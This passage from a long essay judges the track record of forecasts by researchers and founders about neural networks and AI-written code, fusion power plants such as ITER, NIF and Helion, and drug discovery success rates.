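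Computers now do all three of these last things using neural networks that learn from errors, so Rosenblatt was right about both the goal and the general approach. But the perceptron he demonstrated had a single layer of adjustable connections, a design that could never have done them. The report gave no date for them, so the timing of the prediction cannot be scored.

The difficulty appears even with two inputs. Suppose each input *x* is 0 or 1, and a unit responds when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *θ*. To make it respond when exactly one input is on, someone must find numbers that satisfy

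$$w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\leq\theta,\qquad 0\leq\theta$$

The first two conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*θ*. Since *θ* cannot be negative, the sum must also be greater than *θ*, which contradicts the third condition, so no amount of training can find weights that work. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit turns on only when the first unit is on and the second is off.

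Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved much more general limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They knew that their proofs did not cover networks with several layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to such networks] is sterile", but called for research to confirm or reject it. Funders seem to have been less careful, since a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says that money for neural network research soon dwindled to "almost nothing".

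Minsky had built a neural network machine himself in 1951, so he knew the approach first-hand. But he also had a large stake in symbolic AI, which competed with neural networks for the same grants. His verdict on neural networks was wrong, although anyone checking in 1979 would have thought it was correct.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a more careful judgement. In 1963 he called the imitation of nerve cells an important line of research "with a long-range future", but did not expect spectacular results for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He noted that simulated networks had a few thousand cells at most, while the brain had billions. In 1961 he had suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need machines whose individual parts have no simple function of their own, a fair description of a modern neural network. Shannon, who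 had much less at stake on either side, was right about the approach and roughly right about the timing.

### Decades out of favour

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a way to train networks with several layers. It works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts all the connections slightly. Yann LeCun used the method at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits, and banks were using his system to read cheques by the 1990s. But most other researchers turned to methods that had cleaner mathematics and often worked better on the small data sets of the time.

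In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik and Larry Jackel, both researchers at Bell Labs, made two written bets about neural networks. Vapnik, who had developed a rival method, bet Jackel a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would still use networks like those of 1995. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a proper theory of why large networks work well. Jackel lost because nobody had a satisfactory theory by then, and Vapnik lost because LeCun, who had signed as witness, was still using such networks in 2005.

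Most of the field accepted neural networks in 2012, when Hinton and two students entered an annual competition to identify objects in photographs. Their network's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best rival. It used backpropagation and the kind of layers LeCun had designed in the 1980s, with far more data and computing power than were available then. Hinton later said the earlier data sets had been thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow.

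Hinton and LeCun were therefore right about the approach when most experts were wrong. They left few dated forecasts from the years when neural networks were out of favour, so it is hard to judge how well they anticipated the wait from 1986 to 2012. Their critics saw that neural networks did not work very well in 1995 and wrongly concluded that they never would.

Persistence against the majority is not a sign of being right. Lenat persisted with Cyc for nearly forty years, longer than Hinton had to persist with neural networks. The difference is that neural networks kept improving when researchers gave them more data and faster computers, while additional rules did not make Cyc noticeably better at learning. This difference was hard to see before 2012 because nobody could afford to test a very large network.

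LeCun was right about neural networks but was not a reliable judge of later versions of them. In January 2022 he argued on a podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it were as advanced as a "GPT-5000". By the end of that year, the model behind ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations. LeCun has continued to argue that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Progress so far has made that broader claim about the approach's eventual limits harder to defend.

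### Go and radiology

Unlike Simon, the computer scientist Rémi Coulom predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2006 he named *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that judges a position in a game by playing out many partly random continuations and counting the wins. It transformed programs for Go, a board game with far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach. In March 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a strong professional who had given it a four-stone head start. When *Wired* asked how long it would take for a program to win without a handicap, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions.

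A program reached Coulom's goal in less than two years. AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, beat the European Go champion in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined Coulom's tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Coulom was right about the goal and partly right about the approach, but he overestimated the wait by a factor of about five.

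His guess was a reasonable extrapolation of his own method, which had been improving more slowly, but the missing technique came from another research agenda. Founders who know their own approach thoroughly may be too pessimistic when someone else is about to solve their hardest problem. A survey of Go programmers alone would probably not have revealed that a solution was near.

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in late 2026. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists, and in 2025 American training programmes offered about 1,200 places in diagnostic radiology, a record.

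Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. His claim about image analysis has some support. Software now matches specialists on some well-defined tasks, and a Swedish trial of breast screening found that AI support cut the reading workload by 44% with no increase in missed cancers. But his advice to stop training radiologists mattered more to medical schools, and a school that followed it would now be short of staff.

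Hinton's error was mostly about radiology. Deep learning was his own research agenda, but he was an outsider to hospitals, where radiologists, besides reading scans, talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. He predicted with some success what the technology would be able to do, then assumed that it would therefore take over the radiologist's job.

### DeepMind's dates and OpenAI's curves

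DeepMind's founders made unusually specific predictions. Demis Hassabis has said that when he, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010, they thought of building general intelligence as a twenty-year project. In 2011, Legg put the chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

Neither the twenty years nor the 2028 date has passed, so neither forecast has failed. Legg repeated the same median date in 2023, whereas Good's had slipped by about fifteen years within a decade. DeepMind's approach has changed more than Legg's date. The company began with programs that learned to play games by trial and error, but language models have since become central to its work. It now uses trial-and-error learning again, to train those models to reason.

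OpenAI's early case for *scaling*, the idea that simple methods improve predictably with more computing power and data, is perhaps the most successful forecast that researchers in the field have made about their own work. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, described it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He recalled that in 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues measured trends in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trends would continue up to $10 billion.

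A memory from someone whose bet paid off is weak evidence of what they predicted, but in this case there is a dated record. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's *loss*, which is lower when it predicts the next piece of text better, and found that with computing power *C* used efficiently,

$$\text{loss} \propto C^{-0.05}$$

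Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Five such increases would cut it by roughly 44%. GPT-3, which OpenAI published a few months later, followed the trend fairly closely. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that OpenAI's method had used too much computing power on larger models and too little on training data, so the approach needed only correcting.

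The formula predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. Amodei's group was betting that lower loss would bring useful abilities. Amodei said that the group had expected models to be earning billions of dollars and helping people program within five years of 2019, which is what happened. If his recollection is accurate, the group was right about the goal, the approach and the date, which is rare. He also remembered that many people inside and outside OpenAI had disagreed.

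At the same meeting, in March 2025, Amodei extrapolated the trend. He predicted that in two to four years, between March 2027 and March 2029, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He gave this a probability of "maybe 70 or 80 percent". This is one of the few founders' forecasts that include a probability, though judges may well disagree about what counts as the intelligence of a Nobel Prize winner.

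### Code written by AI

Amodei made a shorter-term forecast in the same conversation, and its deadline has now passed. He thought that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant. The interpretation most favourable to him is that he meant Anthropic's own code, for which several figures are available.

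| Date | Source | Measure | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Merged code | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Merged lines | About 50% |
| January 2026 | An Anthropic engineer | Code across the company | "Pretty much 100%" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's share prospectus | Code contributions | Over 90% |

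The second figure comes from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside check by the AI safety group Redwood Research. "Merged" code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared programs. When the six months were up, Amodei said that AI wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. About a month later he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company. When his interviewer pressed him, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

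Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying that he had not edited code by hand for two months. His estimate for the rest of the company was evidently too high, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a lower figure for May. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported the September figure from the amended prospectus. Anthropic therefore seems to have passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast. Amodei was right about the goal and the approach, but reaching 90% took at least twice as long as the longest time he predicted.

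His forecast was less accurate if it is read as covering businesses in general. Another article in Fortune (2026), from the same month as Cherny's claim, put the share of code written by AI at most other businesses at 20% to 40%. It also misstated the forecast's timeframe as six to nine months. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more favourable. Its writer had expected to laugh at the forecast on its anniversary, but instead thought that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code by March 2026.

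Redwood Research had expected Amodei's forecast to fail, and calculated that its own prediction would have outscored his by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit lead means having given twice as much probability to what happened. If Amodei's range implied a 65% chance of success within six months, it left 35% for a longer wait, so Redwood Research must have given a longer wait more than 70%. But Redwood Research then guessed that reaching the 90% level would take nine to fifteen months, which was slightly optimistic or only just right.

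Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, so the share of code written by AI can rise much faster than useful output. Amodei's forecast was late even on this favourable measure. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this overstated the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll, the median estimate among its research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thought even that was somewhat high.

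He made a bolder prediction at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do. The twelve months end in January 2027. Anthropic's own account from earlier in 2026 describes engineers who still set goals and choose which problems matter, so whether the prediction is judged correct will depend heavily on how that work is counted.

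### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

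As evidence, the company reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human labour, and that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The AI also succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January, across several levels of difficulty. Before the deadline, OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

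Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that the claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics and that people still intervene often. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. These tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and human interns need help too, so the figure neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The number of experiments is weaker evidence, because OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025.

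By the stated definition, the goal seems to have been met on time and with the predicted approach. But the target was only eleven months away, and OpenAI controlled the budget, the staff and the test. The prediction is therefore more like a laboratory's estimate of next year's spending than like Simon's forecast about chess. Altman also said "plausible" instead of giving a probability that could be scored.

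The 2028 target will be harder to judge. Kahn describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI would need to specify in advance how much less supervision would meet the target, and who will measure it, for March 2028 to test its forecasting better than September 2026 did.

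## Predictions by fusion researchers and companies

Fusion researchers have predicted working power plants since the 1950s. Their predictions are easier to check than forecasts about machine intelligence, because most of their goals are measurable amounts of energy. Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel to use, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, must be heated to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a *plasma*, a gas of charged particles. Most researchers either confine the plasma with magnets, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, or crush a pellet of fuel with lasers so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

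### What counts as success

A fusion plant must meet three conditions. The plasma must release more energy than the heating system puts into it, which physicists write as *Q* > 1. The whole plant must produce more electricity than it uses, and it must sell that electricity for enough to cover its costs. *Ignition* strictly means that the fusion reactions keep the fuel hot by themselves, but laser researchers usually mean that a shot released more energy than the laser delivered.

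Net electricity is much harder to reach than *Q* > 1. Suppose that a share *h* of the electricity used for heating reaches the plasma, and that the generators turn a share *e* of the heat that comes out back into electricity. The plant makes more electricity than its heating system uses only if

$$e\,(Q+1) > \frac{1}{h}$$

If *h* is 50% and *e* is 40%, *Q* has to be above 4, and higher still for the plant to run its pumps and refrigerators and have electricity left to sell.

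Announcements often blur these goals. In the late 1990s, supporters of the Japanese tokamak JT-60 claimed it produced five watts for every four it consumed. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, explains that this figure was a calculation of what the machine would have produced if its fuel had contained tritium. In 2013 the National Ignition Facility, a giant American laser, released more fusion energy than its fuel had absorbed. This was a real advance, but the output of 14 kilojoules was less than 1% of the 1.8 megajoules the laser had delivered. Someone who had forecast "breakeven" by 2013 could have claimed to be right.

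### How far away fusion seemed

According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi tested this in 2023 by reviewing predictions of when fusion would arrive in 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. Takeda, who co-founded a fusion company, told Gizmodo in *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that expectations had changed over time and that the wait was now getting shorter.

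| Year | Expected wait for the first electricity | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

The expected dates in the last column, found by adding the wait to the year, are less encouraging. The first date has passed without a fusion plant. The expected date then moved 19 years later in one decade and 10 years later in the next. Since 2013 it has stayed at about 2041, so the wait has shrunk only because time has passed. Researchers may have become better at forecasting, but the shrinking wait can't show whether they have, and 2041 is still far off.

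The review's figures are also rough. They come from a curve fitted to 45 publications, little more than one a year. Takeda and his colleagues could not design a systematic search, so they may have missed relevant forecasts. They included magazine articles and counted writers who repeated someone else's number. They sometimes had to guess from context whether a forecast concerned a demonstration plant or a commercial one.

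Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, proposed a gloomier version of the joke after 60 years in the field. In this version, the reactor was 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. The review does not support this. Research began in about 1951, so Turchi's rule gives a wait of 42 years in 1993, more than twice the wait given in the publications, and 72 years in 2023. Turchi was recalling briefings, and briefings that fit a joke are probably easier to remember.

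### Early forecasts

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, told a United Nations conference in 1955 that somebody would find a way to achieve the controlled release of fusion energy within two decades. Bhabha did not run a fusion programme, so this was closer to an outside forecast than a self-forecast. By 1975 no machine was near *Q* = 1, but laboratories had produced small amounts of controlled fusion, which on a lenient reading is all Bhabha had predicted.

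In January 1958 British researchers announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, had apparently achieved fusion in a hot plasma. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain. The laboratory withdrew the claim within months, after finding that the signal came from a few fast particles rather than from plasma that was hot throughout. Cockcroft's figure is one of the few numerical probabilities from the field's early years, though he was interpreting a result rather than forecasting one.

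David Rose, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more cautious about dates. He said in 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, so by 2003 at the latest. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the forecast under its original headline, "Power within 30 years", which is five years shorter than Rose's longest estimate. The forecast failed, and as quoted, it was not conditional on funding.

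Richard Post worked at the Livermore laboratory in California on the *mirror machine*, which traps plasma in a tube with stronger magnetic fields at its ends. In *Fusion*, Post (1971) predicted that fusion power would first be used in the 1980s. Like Simon with his chess forecast, he was extrapolating from a short run of successes. A Soviet tokamak had held its plasma for about a third of the theoretical limit, and a mirror experiment at Livermore had reached nearly 100 million degrees. But Post also wrote that optimism had led the field to "premature rejoicing" before, and that no decisive experiment had yet shown fusion to be feasible. He said his timetable depended on the physics going well for the next five years and on budgets growing.

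Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet tokamak programme, avoided giving a date. In 1972 he said that fusion would be ready when society needed it, which is too vague to check for accuracy.

### Whether money explains the delay

Fusion researchers often reply that their forecasts assumed funding that never came. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, makes this case in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, saying that the field had "sub-critical" funding for much of its history. Budgets surged during the 1970s energy crisis and collapsed after oil prices fell in the 1980s, and the programme then stagnated for twenty years.

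A plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976 supports this view. It estimated when a demonstration plant would be ready at different levels of funding: 1990 at the highest of five levels, and 1993, 1998 and 2005 at the next three. At the lowest, which kept spending roughly level, a practical plant might never be built. Actual spending never rose far above the lowest level, and fell below it during the 1980s. In 1980 President Carter signed a law that made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century a national goal, but Congress did not provide the money. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million mirror machine at Livermore and closed it without running any experiments.

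The four dates in the 1976 plan each depended on a level of funding that the government didn't provide, so they were never tested. Actual funding was closest to the plan's lowest track, for which the planners expected no plant, and none was built. This is weak evidence that they understood the problem, because someone who thought fusion was far harder than they did would have made the same prediction.

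Post's forecast got a partial test, because the American fusion budget grew throughout the decade before his first date, as he had asked. He put spending at about $30 million a year in 1971. By 1980 it was more than $300 million, about five times as much after inflation. The 1980s still brought no fusion power. A lack of money alone does not explain this well, though Post could answer that he had also asked for much more engineering work.

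A lack of money also does not explain much of the trouble at ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France. Its designers want it to release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, which would be *Q* = 10, but it will not generate electricity. When the members signed the founding agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. A later schedule put first plasma in 2020 and full fusion in 2023. By 2017, according to Fumento, these dates had moved to 2025 and 2035, and the estimated cost had quadrupled to €20 billion. In 2024 ITER's managers moved full operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039 and asked for about €5 billion more.

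The members kept paying throughout, but workers found that large components did not fit together properly and that cooling pipes had cracked. Defenders of ITER also blame the political decision to divide manufacturing among the members. This is a fair explanation of the delays, which are therefore weak evidence about whether tokamaks work. But the people who set the dates knew about the division of work, so it does not excuse those dates.

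A funding shortfall can't excuse cost overruns. It doesn't excuse Rose's forecast either, because Rose, like Markram when he promised to simulate a brain, stated no condition about funding. Later fusion researchers had even more reason to state one, because they had seen budgets rise and fall with the price of oil.

### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a better test because it received its funding and outside reviewers recorded their expectations beforehand. Livermore built it mainly for research on nuclear weapons. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a tiny metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel. The laboratory commissioned it in 2009 at a cost of $3.5 billion, seven years late and more than $2 billion over budget, according to Physics Today.

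Hammel's *The NIF Ignition Program* describes Livermore's plan to begin its first ignition campaign in 2010. Achieving ignition that year became the official goal, but the date later slipped to 2012. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that some people already hoped a laser power plant called LIFE would produce commercial power in the 2020s, before ITER was ready.

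JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the plan in *NIF Ignition* (Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues, 2005). According to *Study Cautiously Optimistic on Inertial Confinement Fusion*, the group thought that the critical technologies would probably be ready by 2010 and that success in the first attempts that year was "possible" but "unlikely". In April 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that independent experts still held this view. It also found that Livermore had waited four years to act on a recommendation to set up a standing committee of outside experts. The committee reported to Livermore's director, so the GAO doubted that it could be fully candid.

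The Energy Department then began its own reviews. *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Koonin, 2010) describes the first, a day-and-a-half visit in October 2010 by Steven Koonin, the department's under secretary for science, and several independent experts. In November 2011 Koonin warned that ignition was not certain by the end of the campaign, ten months away. For the department's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), officials asked each outside reviewer for the probability of ignition by 31 December 2012. None thought it likely, and the summary called the chance "extremely low".

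The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition, and Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reported that it had also missed an intermediate milestone. The laser exceeded its design energy, but the American Nuclear Society reported that the experiments had achieved only about a tenth of the conditions needed for ignition. Livermore's simulations had badly mispredicted how the capsules would implode. A later Physics Today article was sympathetic to the scientists, who felt that people would call them failures for missing a deadline they had not set. They may not have chosen the 2012 deadline, but the laboratory's own plan had called for attempting ignition in 2010.

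Experts became less sure after the failure. The Energy Department's final panel said there was too much uncertainty to predict whether NIF's approach would ever work. In 2016 an official report said the question was whether NIF could reach ignition in its existing form, not when. Stephen Bodner, a physicist who had left Livermore in the 1970s and later ran a rival laser programme, had predicted in 1995 that NIF would fail. He told Physics Today that the report had vindicated him.

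NIF achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when it delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to a capsule that released 3.15 megajoules. By a more technical definition, it had already achieved ignition in August 2021, with a shot that released about 70% as much energy as the laser delivered. In April 2025 a shot released 8.6 megajoules, about four times the laser energy. By May 2026, according to Gizmodo, NIF had achieved ignition ten times.

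Livermore was right that its approach could reach ignition, but expected it about twelve years too early. The outside reviewers were much better on timing, though by 2011 they only had to predict that ignition would not happen by the next year, which is usually a safe forecast about a hard problem. JASON's judgement is more impressive because, five years ahead, it expected the equipment to work and the first attempts to fail. Bodner correctly expected the implosions to be uneven but wrongly concluded that nobody could fix them. He was also a consultant to the JASON review, which still did not rule out ignition.

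The hope that laser fusion would supply commercial power in the 2020s now looks almost impossible to fulfill. NIF draws roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, about 35 times the energy released in the 2025 shot. It fires up to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second.

### Helion's successive dates

Private fusion companies have received almost $10 billion over the past decade, according to *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026). Helion, based in Washington State, has made the most aggressive promises. The four oldest forecasts in the table come from a list in SNS's *Profile on: Helion* (2025). They are second-hand, and a blogger may have paraphrased some of them.

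| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Net energy gain | 2017 |
| 2015 | Net energy gain, then a 50-megawatt pilot plant | 2017, then 2019 |
| 2016 | Net energy, then commercial power | About 2018, then 2022 |
| 2018 | Break-even | 2021 |
| 2021 | Net electricity | 2024 |
| 2025 | Some electricity from fusion | 2025 |
| 2026 | Full power from the first commercial plant | End of 2030 |

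From 2014 to 2021, Helion always predicted that it would reach net energy in about two or three years. The 2014 forecast began with "If our physics holds". Unlike a condition about funding, this one leaves open most of what an investor wants to know.

Helion missed its 2024 date for producing net electricity even though it had raised money for the attempt. Helion (2021) announced the date together with a $500 million funding round to pay for Polaris, the prototype that was meant to produce the electricity. In July 2025 the company told S&P Global (*Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant*, 2025) that Polaris would generate electricity later that year, which is a much easier goal than net electricity. Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that by September 2026 Helion had changed its stated goal for Polaris to "demonstrating electricity from fusion".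 Helion explained that people in the industry did not agree on what net electricity meant, but Neuhauser notes that the term is in common use.

In early 2026, Polaris reached 150 million degrees and fused deuterium and tritium, which Helion says no other privately built machine had done. But Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* found no published results showing net power.

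Helion's confidence rests largely on efficiency. Other companies plan to boil water with the heat from fusion, whereas Helion wants to generate current directly by having the expanding plasma push against a magnetic field. The inequality given earlier shows roughly why efficiency matters. If 95% of the energy put in reaches the plasma and 95% of the energy coming out is recovered, *Q* need only exceed 0.11. If each figure is 70%, *Q* has to exceed 1.04, nearly ten times as much.

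Several physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". He also said he was on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. Helion needs the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, and Karl Lackner's group argued that they would not. John Slough, whose research led to the company but who has since split with it, thinks its plasmas will become unstable. Helion answers that each pulse ends before these problems can develop. It publishes so little data that outsiders can't tell whether it knows something they don't.

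Helion is building its first commercial plant, Orion, to supply Microsoft. In February 2026 its chief executive, David Kirtley, told Fortune (2026) that Orion was on schedule to start sending electricity to the grid in 2028. That summer another executive said that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts that year, and by November, Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gave the end of 2030 for full power. The original agreement with Microsoft allowed about a year after opening to reach 50 megawatts, so full power has slipped by about a year, from 2029 to 2030. Meanwhile, Helion is building a small test machine to answer basic questions about how its plasmas form and merge. According to GeekWire, it must answer these questions before it can complete the plant's design.

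### Other companies

Lockheed Martin announced in 2014 that it would build a test reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and a working reactor within ten. It planned a 100-megawatt reactor that would fit in a shipping container. Ian Hutchinson, a physicist at MIT, said at the start that the company seemed to be ignoring the basic physics of confinement. Fumento found that by 2017 the project had got little further than an experiment on confining plasma. Lockheed had not built a working reactor by the end of 2024.

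The head of TAE Technologies, a Californian company, said in 2019 that commercial fusion was about five years away. TAE now promises a plant in the early 2030s, so its date has moved back at least six years in the past seven. General Fusion, a Canadian company, announced in 2021 that it would run a demonstration plant in England in 2025. It later replaced that plan with one for a smaller machine in Canada, and in 2025 it ran short of money and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Funding was a real obstacle, but to predict when the plant would run, the company also had to predict whether investors would keep paying.

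Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has a better record. When it started in 2018, it planned to spend three years developing a powerful new kind of superconducting magnet, and it successfully tested a large one in 2021. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that outside plasma physicists had doubted the magnets most. Shankland works for the company and may have selected doubts that flatter it, but the magnets do work, and the company has since tested 13 of the main ones for SPARC, its demonstration tokamak.

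Commonwealth first expected SPARC to run in 2025, but in August 2026 Shankland wrote that it would start "in coming months". Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced that the company had raised $4 billion by July 2026. It still expects a commercial plant in the early 2030s, close to the 2033 date it gave in 2018. Its vice president of plasma physics says that *Q* > 1 is "not an extremely difficult milestone" because the team designed SPARC to exceed 10. If SPARC reaches a *Q* of 3, it will meet the company's public forecast but fall well short of its design.

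## Predictions by founders in drug discovery

Drug discovery has a record of how often attempts succeed, because companies have tested thousands of drugs in people and regulators have ruled on the results. Fusion power has no such record, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Several approaches to drug discovery also failed for decades before they produced medicines, and their histories show how a founder can be right about an idea but wrong about much else.

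### How often drugs succeed

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. In phase 1, researchers test safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then applies for approval, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

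Analysts usually calculate a drug's chance of approval by multiplying together the shares of drugs that pass each step. The figures below come from two large analyses reviewed in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

| Step | 2003–2011 | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 64% | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 32% | 28.9% |
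| Phase 3 to application | 60% | 57.8% |
| Application to approval | 83% | 90.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 10.4% | 7.9% |

For the later period, the calculation is

$$0.520 \times 0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.079$$

Schuhmacher and colleagues used a simpler method. They counted the active ingredients that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022, and those companies' new drugs that the FDA approved in the same years. There were 2,092 ingredients and 274 approvals, a rate of 13.1%. They report 14.3% because they averaged the companies' individual rates, which gives Novo Nordisk's 29 ingredients as much weight as Pfizer's 234. The rates ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen.

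The two methods differ partly in what they count. If a company tests a drug in three diseases and wins approval for one, Schuhmacher and colleagues count one success in one attempt, while an analyst who follows each use separately counts one in three. Schuhmacher and colleagues call their ratio unbiased, which is too generous, because many ingredients that entered trials late in the period had not had the eight to ten years that testing and approval usually take, and some approvals went to drugs that had entered trials before 2006.

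A fair base rate for a drug entering phase 1 is therefore between 8% and 14%. Success rates have been low for decades. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review, collected 60 overlapping estimates of the failure rate for the years 1963 to 2017, and only one was between 60% and 70%. Phase 2 is the hardest step because it is usually the first real test of whether the idea about the disease is right. The investigators who forecast their own trials were judging a single step like this, whereas a founder is judging the whole sequence, often before it has begun.

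These rates apply to single drugs, but one approach can produce many. If thirty drugs based on one idea each had an independent 7.9% chance of reaching patients, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. But if the idea is wrong, all thirty will fail. A founder needs to know the success rate for approaches, which could be almost anything even when the rate for single drugs is low.

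### From a promising paper to a medicine

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) comes closest to providing a base rate for new ideas. The researchers searched six leading basic science journals and found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each by October 2002.

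| Result by October 2002 | Number out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 |
| Widely used for the licensed purpose | 1 |

There were so few successes that the long-run licensing rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Technologies that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later. Technologies reached clinical testing about eight times faster when a paper had an author in industry, but companies may have been involved with the ideas already closest to use.

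The scientists made promises in their articles without giving probabilities, so nobody can measure how overconfident they were. There was also no comparison group of articles without such promises, so it is unknown whether scientists who see clinical promise in their results are better than chance at spotting it.

### Folkman and the blood supply of tumours

In 1971 the Boston surgeon Judah Folkman proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a tumour can't grow beyond a few millimetres unless new blood vessels reach it. He thought a drug that blocked the growth of new vessels, called *angiogenesis*, could keep tumours tiny. He gave no date for such a drug, and for years many cancer researchers doubted the whole idea.

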